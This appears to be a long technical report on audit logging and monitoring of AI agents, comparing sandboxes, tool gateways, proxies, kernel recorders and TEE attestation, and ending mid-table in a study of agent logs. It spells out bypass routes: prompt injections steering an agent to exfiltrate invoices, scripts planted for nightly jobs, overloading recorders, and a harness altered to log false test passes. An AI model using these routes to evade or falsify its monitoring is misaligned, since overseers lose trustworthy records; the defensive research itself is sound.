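Its project page advertises an audit trail that "the vendor runs but cannot edit". This claim is too strong if the vendor alone keeps the chain because, as the page later explains, the vendor can delete the records of a bad day and recompute the rest. In the package's demonstration, users delete a line and the report detects it, but this shows only that the chain reveals a deletion when the later hashes have not been recomputed.

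Its remedy is a *witness*, an outside party that stores checkpoints. The project calls this proof of completeness, which is also too strong a claim. A witness can reveal that the vendor deleted Tuesday's records after a checkpoint, but not that the package failed to record an email. Customers should also verify the log with their own copy of the software, since a vendor could alter the report page it shows them.

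According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026), the package's author, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the project by running a witness service. He said most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying out the package.

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for the OpenClaw agent that mainly blocks dangerous actions but also keeps a hash-chained log with MACs and periodic checkpoints. The MACs protect the log only from someone who doesn't have the key. PRISM's threat model excludes an attacker who controls the whole machine.

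PRISM keeps enforcing its rules if the audit log temporarily fails, but it may then allow an action without recording it. In Li's tests on a synthetic log of 200 records, verification took less than 9 milliseconds, even with the checkpoints included. Li lists the tamper-detection rate among the measures for a full evaluation but doesn't report it.

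## Recorders that every action must pass through

Hash chains and checkpoints can't help with an email that the harness never recorded or recorded falsely. For these cases, a developer can move the recorder out of the harness's process and put it between the agent and the outside world, so that no email leaves until the recorder has handled it.

### The reference monitor

Operating-system designers worked on a similar problem half a century ago. In 1972, James P. Anderson led a study for the US Air Force that described the *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or another protected resource. It has to meet three requirements:

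- *Always invoked*: no program can reach the resource without going through the monitor.
- *Tamperproof*: the programs under its control can't change it.
- *Small enough to verify*: people can analyse and test all of it.

A reference monitor decides whether to permit each action, so every action must pass through it. A recorder needs the same position even if it permits everything, because it can then hold back an action, such as sending an email, until it has stored the intent record.

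In-process loggers are not always invoked, because a new tool or a stray code path can bypass them. Even a carefully written logger is not tamperproof against a level 3 attacker, whose code has the same permissions as the logger. In-process loggers are also hard to verify, because a bug anywhere in the harness could corrupt them. A reviewer would have to check the whole harness and every extension it loads.

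Running the recorder as a separate process under its own account can make it tamperproof at level 3. The agent may still have ways to act that bypass the recorder, and three common designs handle this differently.

### A supervisor that starts the agent

nono is an open-source *sandbox*, a program that restricts which files, commands and network connections another program can use. nolabs-ai's *nono*, the project's own page, and an example from the Kubernetes project, which makes software for running containers, together describe a run like this:

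1. The operator writes a profile that lists what the agent may use.
2. nono starts a supervisor process, which stays outside the sandbox and reads the real passwords from secure storage.
3. The supervisor starts the agent inside the sandbox. On Linux, the kernel enforces the restrictions through a feature called Landlock.
4. When the agent calls a controlled tool, nono starts that tool in a separate sandbox with its own files, network rules and credentials.
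5. The supervisor records each decision about a command or network request. When the session ends, it computes Merkle roots over the records and signs the session with a key that the agent can't reach.

The agent gets random stand-ins instead of real passwords, and the supervisor swaps in the real ones when it forwards an approved request. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), a tool's authority expires when its call finishes, so a stolen stand-in should soon be useless.

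In a small test in the Kubernetes example, the agent could use a tool to run one fixed query against a log service. When the agent changed the query, nono refused to start the tool. A different command did start, but nono blocked its network request. Both refusals went into the signed log. Checking at two points helps an audit because the second record shows what a command tried to do after it started, which its name and arguments may not reveal.

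An action can escape the supervisor if the sandbox is missing or the profile permits too much. nono deals with a missing sandbox by refusing to run on a kernel without Landlock. Later prompts can't lift the restrictions either, because the sandbox is irreversible once applied, according to a conference abstract from OpenSSF (2026), a foundation for open-source security. An overly permissive profile is harder to guard against. For example, if the agent may write to a shared folder and a nightly job outside the sandbox runs any scripts in it, the agent could leave a script there whose actions would bypass the supervisor. Trusted programs should therefore never run files from a folder the agent can write to.

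The supervisor shares a machine with the agent, so an attacker with administrator rights (level 4) controls both. Kubernetes advises storing finished sessions in immutable storage elsewhere and managing the signing identity outside the group of machines that runs the agent. This protects finished sessions but not the one in progress.

### A gateway for tool calls

A tool gateway is a separate service that receives each tool call before it runs. Some gateways only authorize the call, and others also carry it out.

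Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a gateway that gives permission. A reminder from the clerk's agent would go through it as follows:

1. The model replies with a tool call. A hook that AEGIS has patched into the harness catches the reply and pauses the agent.
2. The hook sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway.
3. The gateway extracts all the text in the arguments, searches it for 22 patterns typical of attacks and applies the operator's policies.
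4. It answers "allow", "block" or "pending", which means that a person has to decide. It also adds the decision to a signed, hash-chained log.
5. If the answer is "allow", the harness sends the email itself.

The harness sends the email, so it still needs the mail password. A level 3 attacker can take the password and contact the mail provider without triggering the hook. Yuan and colleagues exclude this case, as they assume the hook can be trusted and don't cover calls made outside it. AEGIS can keep its log out of the attacker's reach, but it can't ensure that the log includes every email. An "allow" in the log records only a decision and, like an intent record, doesn't show whether the email was sent.

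*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes OpenParallax, a prototype that divides the agent into two processes. The agent process holds the conversation and calls the model. It has no access to files and can connect only to the model provider and to the second process, the engine. The engine checks each proposed call, runs it if it passes, and keeps a hash-chained log that the agent process can't read or change.

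OpenParallax tests its sandbox at every start, a check that other designs could easily copy. Before any user input arrives, the agent process tries to write a file, read a known file, connect to an unauthorized address and inspect the engine. All four attempts should fail, and OpenParallax does not run if any of them succeeds. The engine logs the results, which gives an auditor evidence that the sandbox worked at the start of each run.

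Fokou reports that the engine blocked 277 of 280 harmful calls in its default configuration and none of 50 legitimate ones. He had refined the rules after earlier tests exposed gaps, so the block rate may be lower on attacks he hasn't seen. More importantly for a log, the test program sent every call straight to the engine, so the result measures how well the engine judges the calls it receives but not whether an agent could bypass it.

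Scripts are a problem for both gateways. Fokou acknowledges that the engine checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. The engine also has full access to the machine, so a harmful script it runs might reach the log from the trusted side. Running each command in its own sandbox, as nono does, would prevent that.

Some evidence suggests that such indirect routes are common. Vaughan (2026), a blogger summarizing a paper by Zheng and colleagues, reports that checks on tool calls detected only 34–40% of violations of rules drawn from 64 software projects. The other violations happened indirectly, for example through a script that the agent wrote and later ran. These were coding agents, which work mostly by running commands. An agent that can only read invoices and send email has far fewer indirect routes available.

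### A network proxy as the only way out

A *proxy* is a server that forwards network traffic. If the sandbox lets the agent connect only to the proxy, then scripts, subprocesses and forgotten code paths have to use it too. The proxy can record traffic without identifying the tool that caused it, so it covers routes that a tool gateway would miss.

nono includes such a proxy. According to nono's documentation, it runs outside the sandbox and has two main modes. In tunnel mode, the agent asks for a connection to a named server. The proxy checks the name against a list of permitted servers, then passes the encrypted data through without reading it. In reverse mode, the agent sends an unencrypted request to the proxy over a connection inside the machine, along with a temporary token. The proxy checks the token, adds the real key and forwards the request to the service, so it handles the request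 in readable form.

If the proxy permits tunnel mode for the mail provider, an attacker could open an account with the same provider and have the agent send invoices from it. The proxy's log would show only a connection to the usual provider. The operator can prevent this by allowing only reverse mode for that provider.

The agent might also obtain a real key from somewhere else. Many cloud machines can request credentials from a *metadata service* at a fixed address, and nono's proxy always blocks those addresses. Docker, which makes container software, also gives agents in its sandboxes a placeholder and keeps the real credential outside, but it has an option that sends real login tokens into the sandbox. An auditor should check whether this option is on, because an agent with a real token may no longer need the proxy to add one.

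A proxy on the agent's own machine also depends on the sandbox around the agent. Infisical, which makes software for managing passwords and keys, explains that the sandbox has to block the agent's access to the proxy's files and to every other network route. Developers sometimes only set an environment variable that directs programs to the proxy. Ordinary programs follow this setting, but an attacker's program can ignore it.

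No network proxy can record an effect that stays on the machine, such as the deletion of the invoice folder.

### What each log shows about one email

Suppose the agent sends Brown a reminder through the mail provider's web interface for programs. The designs would record different things about it:

| Recorder | What its log can show | Published delay |
|---|---|---|
| nono's supervisor | The command and its arguments, if the email tool is a controlled command, and the decision on the network request | No measurement |
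| AEGIS | The proposed recipient and text, and the decision | 8.3 milliseconds (median) |
| OpenParallax | The proposed email, the rule applied and the decision | Under 1 millisecond for fixed rules, about 2 seconds for other checks (medians) |
| Proxy in tunnel mode | The provider's address and the time | No measurement |
| Proxy in reverse mode | The full request and the provider's answer, if the operator chooses to log them | No measurement |

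A network log can include a little more detail than the tunnel entry does. OpenShell, a sandbox from NVIDIA, also logs which program tried to connect. That could have settled whether the agent or a person sent the fourth email in the March case, if both used the same machine.

nono's page advertises a "zero latency" sandbox, which is a slogan rather than a result. Yuan and colleagues timed 1,000 calls with the gateway running locally, so a gateway on another machine would add network time. In OpenParallax, emails go to a second language model by default. That check took a median of 2.1 seconds on the attacks Fokou timed. If ordinary emails take as long, the clerk's forty reminders would need an extra minute and a half.

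Nearly all of this time is spent judging the call. Agent Flight Recorder writes a chained record in far less than a millisecond, so a gateway that only records, or applies a few fixed rules, should add little delay compared with the model and the mail server.

Such a gateway would also be easier to verify. OpenParallax's trusted engine contains not only the log but also a web server, a browser controller, a connection to MCP servers and a text classifier. A flaw in any of them could affect the records. Putting the recorder in its own process would leave much less code to check.

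### Who holds the mail password

In one design, a gateway carries out the email agent's calls, and the harness and gateway run under separate accounts. The harness proposes a reminder to Brown and presents a token that works only at the gateway. The gateway checks the recipient, chooses a message ID and stores an intent record. It then signs in to the mail provider, sends the email, records the provider's answer and returns the result to the harness.

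Suppose the developer installs this gateway but leaves the mail password in the harness's settings, perhaps as a fallback. A prompt injection leads the agent to run a command that reads the password and emails Brown's invoice to a stranger. The provider accepts the email, but the gateway's log has no record of it.

If only the gateway has the password, the result is different. Three conditions are enough to guarantee a record:

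1. The provider accepts email from the company's account only with this password.
2. Only the gateway has the password.
3. The gateway stores a durable intent record before it contacts the provider.

Any email that the provider accepted from the account must then have come from the gateway, which must have recorded it first. An attacker who has taken over the harness can still ask the gateway to email a stranger, but the gateway will record the recipient.

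Each condition can fail. Mail providers often issue access tokens or extra passwords for the same account, and a clerk may be signed in to it from a browser. Old copies of the password may survive in backups or settings files, so the company should change the password when it installs the gateway. The gateway's code determines whether it always records before sending.

The guarantee covers only email sent with that password. An attacker could put the login details for their own mail account in the injected text, and an agent that can run commands might use them. To prevent this, the operator also has to block the agent's direct network access, so credential separation works best combined with a proxy.

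The gateway also can't verify everything it records. It can confirm that the email went to Brown's address because it sent the email. The clerk's name and the reason for the email come only from the harness, which could supply false ones if compromised. The record should mark such fields as reported by the harness. The gateway should get approvals directly from the server that issues them.

Agent Assembly, a project that combines several of these recorders, makes the same distinction. It labels its library inside the agent's process untrusted and "advisory preflight only". Its trusted parts are a separate runtime, a network proxy and a layer in the kernel. The library can add detail from inside the harness, while the other parts are meant to catch actions that bypass it. Agent Assembly's *Audit and assurance* (2026) claims that an agent has no path to alter or suppress its own history, but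 presents no test of this. The project also notes that the build behind one of its guides ran on macOS, where the kernel layer doesn't work.

### Proving which gateway ran

Credential separation keeps the agent from sending email unrecorded, but the company (level 5) still controls the gateway. The company could install a version that doesn't log emails to a particular competitor, and a customer reading the log can't tell which version wrote it.

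*Remote attestation* addresses this by using a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the machine's other software. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that a TEE can give outsiders cryptographic proof that it is running specific, unmodified code, even if they have no access to the machine.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used a TEE to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter. The same steps would work for a recording gateway:

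1. The company publishes the gateway's code and loads the program into the TEE, which computes a fingerprint of it, m.
2. The gateway handles a request x and produces a result r. It computes a second fingerprint, d = H(x, r).
3. The TEE puts m and d in a document and signs it with a key that the company can't reach.
4. The customer checks the signature, computes m independently from the published code, and recomputes d from the request and result.

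If r includes the new log record and the latest fingerprint in the chain, the document ties that state of the log to a known program. A gateway modified to skip the competitor's emails would have a different m. In their tests, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the filter's code ten times and altered the signed document and the agent's response 100 times each. Verification caught every change, as expected from the mathematics.

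Running in the TEE made the filter and the agent's responses 25–38% slower. Producing each document took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The server cost $0.192 an hour (roughly $140 a month), compared with $0.0104 an hour (roughly $8 a month) for an ordinary one that could run the agent. Most of the difference is because this TEE needs more memory. The price seems modest for a company that has to convince a suspicious customer.

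The most serious remaining risk is that attestation identifies the program that ran but can't show that every email went through it. The company owns the mail account and can create another password for it. Unless the provider refuses all credentials except the attested gateway's, an auditor still has to compare the gateway's count of emails with the provider's.

The company also controls what happens outside the TEE. It can temporarily switch off the gateway, discard records after they leave the TEE, or restart the gateway from an old copy of its log. Customers need their own checkpoints to detect discarded records or a restart from an old log.

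An attested program gets a valid signature even if it has bugs. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent loaded into the TEE later isn't part of the fingerprint, and that a flaw in the program might let the agent run commands inside the TEE. A recording gateway can avoid this problem by keeping the agent outside the TEE.

Finally, the customer has to trust whoever makes or runs the hardware. Jin and colleagues trusted AWS to compute the fingerprint correctly and protect the signing key. Anyone who extracted such a key could sign false documents, which is a greater worry if the company keeps the machine on its own premises.

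Some researchers go further and put the whole agent in trusted hardware. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a platform that isolates agents, models and user data from the cloud they run in. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this field, Omega checks its policies inside the TEE before any tool call proceeds. The survey also reports that attackers can easily impersonate MCP tool servers that lack attestation. The same risk applies to a recording gateway, because a false mail server could accept a reminder, return an invented message ID and deliver nothing. For a well-known mail provider, checking its ordinary security certificate should be enough.

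### Outages and sensitive data

The usual objection to gateways is that one broken component can stop every agent. Obsidian Security says that when platform teams hear of another intermediary, they expect added delay and "a fresh single point of failure". It calls this reaction rational, since the teams remember outages caused by similar equipment, but it also sells an alternative and so has a reason to stress the problem.

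An in-process logger avoids the problem, because it runs whenever the harness runs. A gateway that is available 99.9% of the time would be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During that time, a fail-closed agent could draft reminders but not send them. A company that needs higher availability can run two gateways. If they failed independently, both would be down at once for less than three seconds a month.

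Real failures are often not independent. An expired certificate or a faulty policy update would stop both gateways together, so the operator should update them one at a time. Each gateway should number its own records, and the auditor needs a list of all the gateways. Otherwise a company could withhold one gateway's log, and nothing in the other log would reveal it.

A break-in at the gateway would be worse than an outage, because the attacker would get every password the gateway holds. But giving the passwords to the agents instead is not obviously safer. Twenty agents that send mail would hold twenty copies of the mail password, all in programs that read text from strangers. The operator can limit the damage from a break-in by giving the gateway credentials that only permit sending, and by using separate gateways for email and payments.

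Attackers may want the gateway's log as much as its passwords, since the log could contain the text of every email. Agent Assembly removes prompts, model replies, tool arguments and tool results before it stores a record. A scanner then replaces any passwords it finds in the remaining fields with a label. Agent Assembly also drops top-level fields it doesn't recognize but counts them, so an operator can notice if a new version of the agent sends information that isn't logged.

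This limits what a thief could learn from the log, but it may also leave too little for an auditor. If the recipient appears only among the tool's arguments, the log can't show who received Brown's invoice. The gateway should copy the recipient, the attachment's fingerprint and the provider's message ID into separate fields. If the company needs the email text for disputes, it can encrypt each email under a separate key, as Agent Flight Recorder does, and keep those keys away from the gateway.

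## Recorders that watch from the operating system

If a script deletes the invoice folder, a network proxy records nothing, and the harness may log only that a script ran. But the deletion has to go through the operating system's kernel, as does every file change, program start and network connection on the machine. A recorder in the kernel can therefore cover actions that bypass the harness's logger, without the developer having to change the agent or send its calls through a gateway.

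### System calls and eBPF

To open a file or send data, a program has to make a *system call*, a request to the kernel. On Linux, *execve* starts a program, *openat* opens a file, *unlink* deletes one and *connect* opens a network connection. Scripts and subprocesses make the same calls. Where the harness logs only that a reminder script ran, a kernel record could show that the script contacted the mail provider and then deleted a folder.

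In the Linux audit system, the kernel compares each system call with rules that an administrator has loaded. If a rule matches, the kernel writes a text record with the time, the process, the user and the call's arguments, and queues it for the audit daemon to store.

Newer recorders mostly use *eBPF*, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel. Before accepting a program, the kernel checks that the program will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't. The program then runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a particular system call or a call to a function inside an ordinary application.

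*eAudit*, by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, lists 80 system calls that its eBPF recorder logs to trace how data moves between programs and files. The recorder leaves out the data itself, so its log shows that a program wrote to a file or connection but not what it wrote.

Any such recorder logs only the system calls that its rules select. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) checked seven common rule sets against 164 published programs that exploit kernel flaws. The best set would have logged only 15.4% of a program's system calls on average, and five of the seven would have logged nothing for more than 40% of the programs. Most attacks on an email agent wouldn't need a kernel flaw, so these percentages don't apply to them. But an auditor should still read the rules before treating a missing record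 as evidence that nothing happened. For the clerk's agent, the rules should cover at least program starts, file changes and deletions, and connections.

### How AgentSight links actions to model replies

A list of system calls is hard to interpret without knowing what the model had asked for. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe an open-source recorder that captures both. On the clerk's machine, it would work like this:

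1. One eBPF program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, in a library such as OpenSSL. It copies the request to the model before encryption and the reply after decryption.
2. Another records program starts, opened files and connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.
3. Ordinary software outside the kernel links the events to the model's replies. It uses the process tree, the time (an action within 100–500 milliseconds of a reply) and matching text, such as a file name that appears in both the reply and a system call.
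4. A second language model reads the linked events, describes anything suspicious and gives a confidence score.

If the model asks for invoice 14 and the harness opens that file 20 milliseconds later, all three signals agree. An email that needs approval is harder to link to the model's reply. If the clerk takes a minute to approve it, the time window has passed, and Brown's address doesn't appear in the arguments of the *connect* call. That leaves only the process tree, which links the connection to the agent but not to a particular reply. The paper's claim that the signals "definitively establish" causes is therefore too strong.

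#### Cost and test cases

Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead with Claude Code, a coding agent, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, exploring a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% longer and compiling a program 0.4% longer. The average is 2.9%, which is advertised as under 3%.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, later measured AgentSight's overhead on similar tasks with a newer version of Claude Code and got 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. Overhead fell by half for writing code but rose for exploring a repository, so the figures for single tasks probably reflect chance variation between runs as much as AgentSight itself. The overhead seems low enough for most agents.

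The evidence that AgentSight finds problems comes from three case studies:

- A coding agent followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the run as an attack.
- A research agent kept repeating a failed web search. The second model identified the loop and its cause.
- Six coding agents worked on one project. The trace of 3,153 events showed that they sometimes held each other up by locking files.

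Only the first case involves an attack. The paper does not report a detection rate, how often harmless runs raised false alarms, or how many links were wrong or events lost. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, and the *LogJack* tests showed that such text can steer a model. Auditors should therefore treat its verdict as a pointer to the underlying events, which they can check.

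#### Actions that happen later

Suppose the agent saves a script in a shared folder, and a nightly job runs it. The job isn't a descendant of the agent's process and starts hours after the model's reply, so AgentSight would neither record it nor link it to the agent. Bao and colleagues designed AgentLoupe for such cases. It numbers each new request to the model, and its eBPF programs pass the number from a process to the files it writes, and from a file to any process that opens it. When the nightly job opens the script, its actions get the number of the request that led to the script.

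AgentLoupe traced both attacks that Bao and colleagues tried. In one, a scheduled job ran the agent's script after the agent had finished, and in the other, one session planted instructions that a later session followed. The tool increased the running time of the three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues didn't run AgentSight on either attack, so their claim that it would miss both is based on its design.

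They also haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's links are wrong. If the agent edits a file that many programs read, the number could spread to activity that has little to do with the agent. AgentLoupe limits this by assigning a new number at each request and storing a reference to the old one.

### The semantic gap

Zheng and colleagues use the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what an agent is trying to do and the low-level actions that a system monitor records. The table illustrates this gap by comparing a typical system-call log of the reminder to Brown with a detailed harness log.

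| | Kernel record | Harness record |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Process 4121 opened a connection and wrote 2,300 bytes | The email tool sent a message |
| Destination | The mail provider's network address | Brown's email address |
| Content | None | The reminder text and invoice 14 |
| Purpose | None | The clerk's request to remind customers |
| Authority | The account that runs the agent | The clerk's approval at 10:13 |
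| Result | The provider returned 400 bytes | The provider accepted the message and gave it an ID |

If the agent had sent Brown's invoice to a stranger through the same provider, the kernel record might differ only in the number of bytes. A reader can't reliably count emails from the record either, because a program can send several messages over one connection. A reply doesn't show whether the provider accepted the email, let alone whether the email reached Brown.

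AgentSight's probe on the encryption library could narrow the gap. If the mail tool uses the same library, a similar probe could copy the email, including its recipient and text, before it is encrypted. The log would then hold customers' correspondence and possibly the mail password, so it would need the same protection as a gateway's log. If an approval exists only in the harness, the log still couldn't prove that the clerk gave it.

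The gap is much narrower for files. The kernel carries out a deletion, so its record can include the file's name and whether the operation succeeded. An investigator who wants to know what a script did to the invoice folder would learn more from the kernel record than from the harness log.

### Events lost under load

Kernel recorders, like telemetry libraries, can lose records when events arrive faster than the recorder can store them. Sekar and colleagues tested four recorders on two simple workloads, one of which simulates a mail server. When the mail-server workload ran at full speed, the research systems CamFlow and ProvBPF dropped about 66% and 98% of the events counted, respectively. Sysdig, a widely used tool, captured everything only when the researchers slowed the workload about threefold. The Linux audit system lost nothing, but it made the workloads run five to eight times slower.

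Heavier loads gave a different result. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, ran seven benchmarks with 16 threads each:

| Recorder | Share of log data lost |
|---|---|
| QuickLog2, which adds signatures to the Linux audit system | 31–98% |
| eAudit | 0–4.9% |
| Nitro, Zhao and colleagues' own recorder | 0–2.2% |

Zhao and colleagues blame QuickLog2's losses on the audit system, which discards records under load. These losses don't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because Sekar and colleagues ran one thread at a time and the audit system could slow that thread to a manageable pace. eAudit's losses do conflict with its designers' claim that it avoids data loss even at peak load. In the benchmark closest to a coding agent's work, compiling the Linux kernel, eAudit and Nitro lost nothing and QuickLog2 lost 31%.

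The clerk's agent would normally produce far fewer events than these benchmarks, but an attacker could raise the number. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a process without administrator rights can overload a recorder just by being very active. Under this load, Sysdig dropped up to 90% of events, while recorders that tried to keep everything slowed other applications by up to 59.1% on average. An attacker who can steer an agent that has a command tool (level 2) might be able to cause either problem.

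Their remedy, NoDrop, makes each process use its own share of processor time to handle its own records. A very active process therefore slows itself down but can't push out other processes' records. NoDrop added an average overhead of 6.58% to applications. An operator who can't use such a system can at least limit the number of processes the agent may start, and send the count of lost records to another machine.

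### Between the event and safe storage

Even a recorder that captures every event usually holds each record in memory briefly before writing it to the log file. Sekar and colleagues stopped their workloads at random times and counted the records that had not yet reached the file. The averages ranged from about 52,000 to 435,000, or up to roughly a second of activity. Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues showed in *Logging to the Danger Zone* (2020) that an attacker who gains administrator rights can remove the records of the break-in while they are still in memory. A hash chain that the recorder computes later doesn't help, because it covers only the remaining records.

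eAudit shortens the interval about a hundredfold by using smaller records and buffers, and by another factor of a hundred for the most important calls. KennyLoggings, from Paccagnella and colleagues, instead signs each record in the kernel as the event occurs. Nitro does this with eBPF, so the operator doesn't need a modified kernel. Both replace the signing key after each record, as in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, so an attacker who arrives later can't forge a valid signature for an earlier record. But KennyLoggings stores its signatures unencrypted, and Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore delete the latest records without being detected. Nitro encrypts the signatures it stores to prevent this. An auditor using Nitro would know that something was missing but might not be able to recover it.

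#### A separate device for the log

*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) preserves the records by moving them to a small computer connected by USB, whose parts cost $120. That computer accepts new records from the monitored machine but deletes old ones only on an administrator's signed request.

Waiting for the device at every event would be too slow, so HardLog waits only before 11 kinds of system call that attackers often use to take control, mainly program starts and permission changes. All earlier records must reach the device before the call can proceed. Other records arrive within 15 milliseconds. If the device is full, programs that attempt a logged action must pause, so HardLog fails closed.

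This comes close to the write-ahead rule, but Ahmad and colleagues chose the 11 calls with break-ins in mind. Connections and file deletions aren't among them, so an agent could delete an invoice up to 15 milliseconds before the record is safe. Anyone adapting HardLog for agents would want to add the calls that cause the agent's effects. An email agent makes few such calls, so the extra waiting would probably be tolerable.

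Ahmad and colleagues considered 15 milliseconds short enough, because the attacks they examined took hundreds of milliseconds. But OmniLog, which all three later worked on with Gandhi, reports that even a simple attack needed only about 5 milliseconds. OmniLog lets each event proceed only after putting the event's record in memory that the operating system can't reach. A small monitor with higher hardware privileges than the kernel guards this memory.

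#### What the defences cost

| System | Main protection | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| KennyLoggings | Signs each record as the event occurs | 8–11% on workloads that produce many records |
| HardLog | Moves records to a separate device | 6.3% on average, 48% for the Redis data store |
| OmniLog | Stores each record in protected memory before the event | 3.2% on Arm processors, 3.6% on x86 |
| eAudit | Shortens the interval | 4.5% |
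| Nitro | Signs records using eBPF | On ordinary programs, over four times better than QuickLog2 on average |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different machines and programs. eAudit's figure also compares the recorder's processor time with the workload's, whereas other researchers measured how much the programs slowed down. In HardLog's tests, the standard Linux audit system had an overhead of 9.5%, so protecting the records doesn't have to add more overhead than ordinary auditing.

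Availability may be a bigger obstacle than speed. HardLog's code, for example, is a research prototype, and its project page, *Hardlog* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022), has been read-only since August 2025. Most operators will have to use an ordinary audit tool and forward its records to another machine as quickly as they can. The records are unprotected for a short time before they are forwarded, but this is much better than keeping them in a file that the agent's own tools can edit.

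### Which attackers a kernel recorder withstands

An attacker who supplies text or steers tool calls (levels 1 and 2) can't change what the kernel records, except possibly by overloading it. The same is true at level 3 if the harness runs under an ordinary account, because code with that account's permissions can't remove the probes or edit the stored records. This is the main advantage over an in-process log. But if the harness runs with administrator rights, the attacker's commands do too, and level 3 becomes level 4.

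Probes on an encryption library offer less protection than probes on system calls because they cover only programs that use the library. A level 3 attacker's program might therefore leave no readable copy of its traffic, though the kernel would still record the connection.

At level 4, the attacker controls the kernel and can stop or falsify its records. HardLog and OmniLog are designed to protect only the records made before the takeover, and Gandhi and colleagues call anything logged after it "worthless". The earlier records may show how the attacker got in, but they can't show which invoices left the machine afterwards.

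A kernel recorder offers little protection against the company itself (level 5), because the company chooses the rules and can turn the recorder off. Both designs assume that the machine's administrators are honest.

### Observing a virtual machine from outside

Suppose the company runs the agent in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines, sits outside it and can provide its virtual network card and disk. An attacker who becomes administrator inside the virtual machine controls its kernel, which makes the kernel's log unreliable. But network traffic still has to go through the virtual network card, so the hypervisor can keep recording connections. To stop it, the attacker would have to break out of the virtual machine or take over the machine hosting it some other way.

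The semantic gap is wider from outside the virtual machine, because the hypervisor handles network packets and blocks of disk data rather than named programs and files. If the agent deletes an invoice, the hypervisor may record only that a few disk blocks changed. Software outside can examine the virtual machine's memory to try to work out what is running, but it has to interpret data that the attacker can change.

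Ahmad and colleagues decided against protected storage outside the virtual machine for HardLog because sharing the existing disk through a hypervisor noticeably slows every access, and a separate disk requires extra hardware. This matters less if the company already runs its agents in virtual machines, because it already has much of that overhead.

A kernel recorder inside the virtual machine works well with a connection log kept outside it. The recorder supplies program and file names and sends its records out of the machine immediately. If the log later shows connections that the recorder missed, the auditor can tell roughly when the recorder stopped being reliable. When a cloud provider runs the hypervisor and keeps the log, the company can't rewrite it either, although the company could still run the agent somewhere else.

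## Checking the agent's log against an independent record

Gateways, proxies and kernel recorders give an auditor a second record of what an agent did. The auditor then has to compare it with the agent's own log, which may use a different format and cover slightly different events. *Hearsay* tested such a comparison on several hundred runs of coding agents and measured how much a reader can tell from the agent's log alone.

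### Sixteen frameworks with one writer each

The researchers first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Cline, Aider and OpenAI's Codex. They found no log that an outsider could check against something the harness hadn't written. Three frameworks keep an append-only log meant for audit, but the harness writes it. One of the three adds a checksum, which the harness also computes. The other thirteen have no append-only audit log.

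A language model read each framework's source code and judged it three times, and it had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found none that qualified. People reviewed only the verdict on Aider, where the models disagreed, and agreed with the first model. The models may have overlooked a feature, but they would have to be wrong about several frameworks to change the overall result. The study covers only frameworks with public source code, which excludes closed products such as Claude Code.

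### Logs that are false or incomplete when written

The researchers then added a hash chain to Aider's log and modified Aider to write an inaccurate log during the run. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that the agent had rerun the tests and all of them had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody changed the log afterwards.

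SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, lost records without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 19 logs lacked at least one tool call. The model sent 412 calls, and 37 (9%) were missing from the logs. Of these, 21 were parallel calls, 14 had a rejected argument, and the researchers couldn't explain the other 2.

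These gaps hide what the model tried to do but not any effects, because SWE-agent never carried out the calls it refused. If one of three refused calls would have emailed invoices to a stranger, an investigator looking for attempted leaks would find no trace of it in the log.

How often this happens depends on the model. Counted the same way for every set of runs, 4 of 28 SWE-agent logs were misleading with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. A developer who tests a log with one model should test it again after switching to another. Across all five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

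### What a reader can tell from the log alone

The five harnesses worked on fourteen programming tasks, eight based on real production faults and six from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. In the main set of 140 runs, the agent used Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers gave the logs to three language models and asked them what fault the agent had been working on. These three models also received the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes, neither of which the harness had written.

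An in-process log is useful for debugging. With the log, Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 74%. With only the final code, none of the three models did so in more than 17%. Five people each read one log per task, and a majority of them named the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks.

Readers were much worse at noticing altered logs. The researchers took 115 logs and made a copy of each with one entry removed, rewritten or added. Each reader saw either the original or the copy, without knowing which, and judged whether someone had altered it.

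| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
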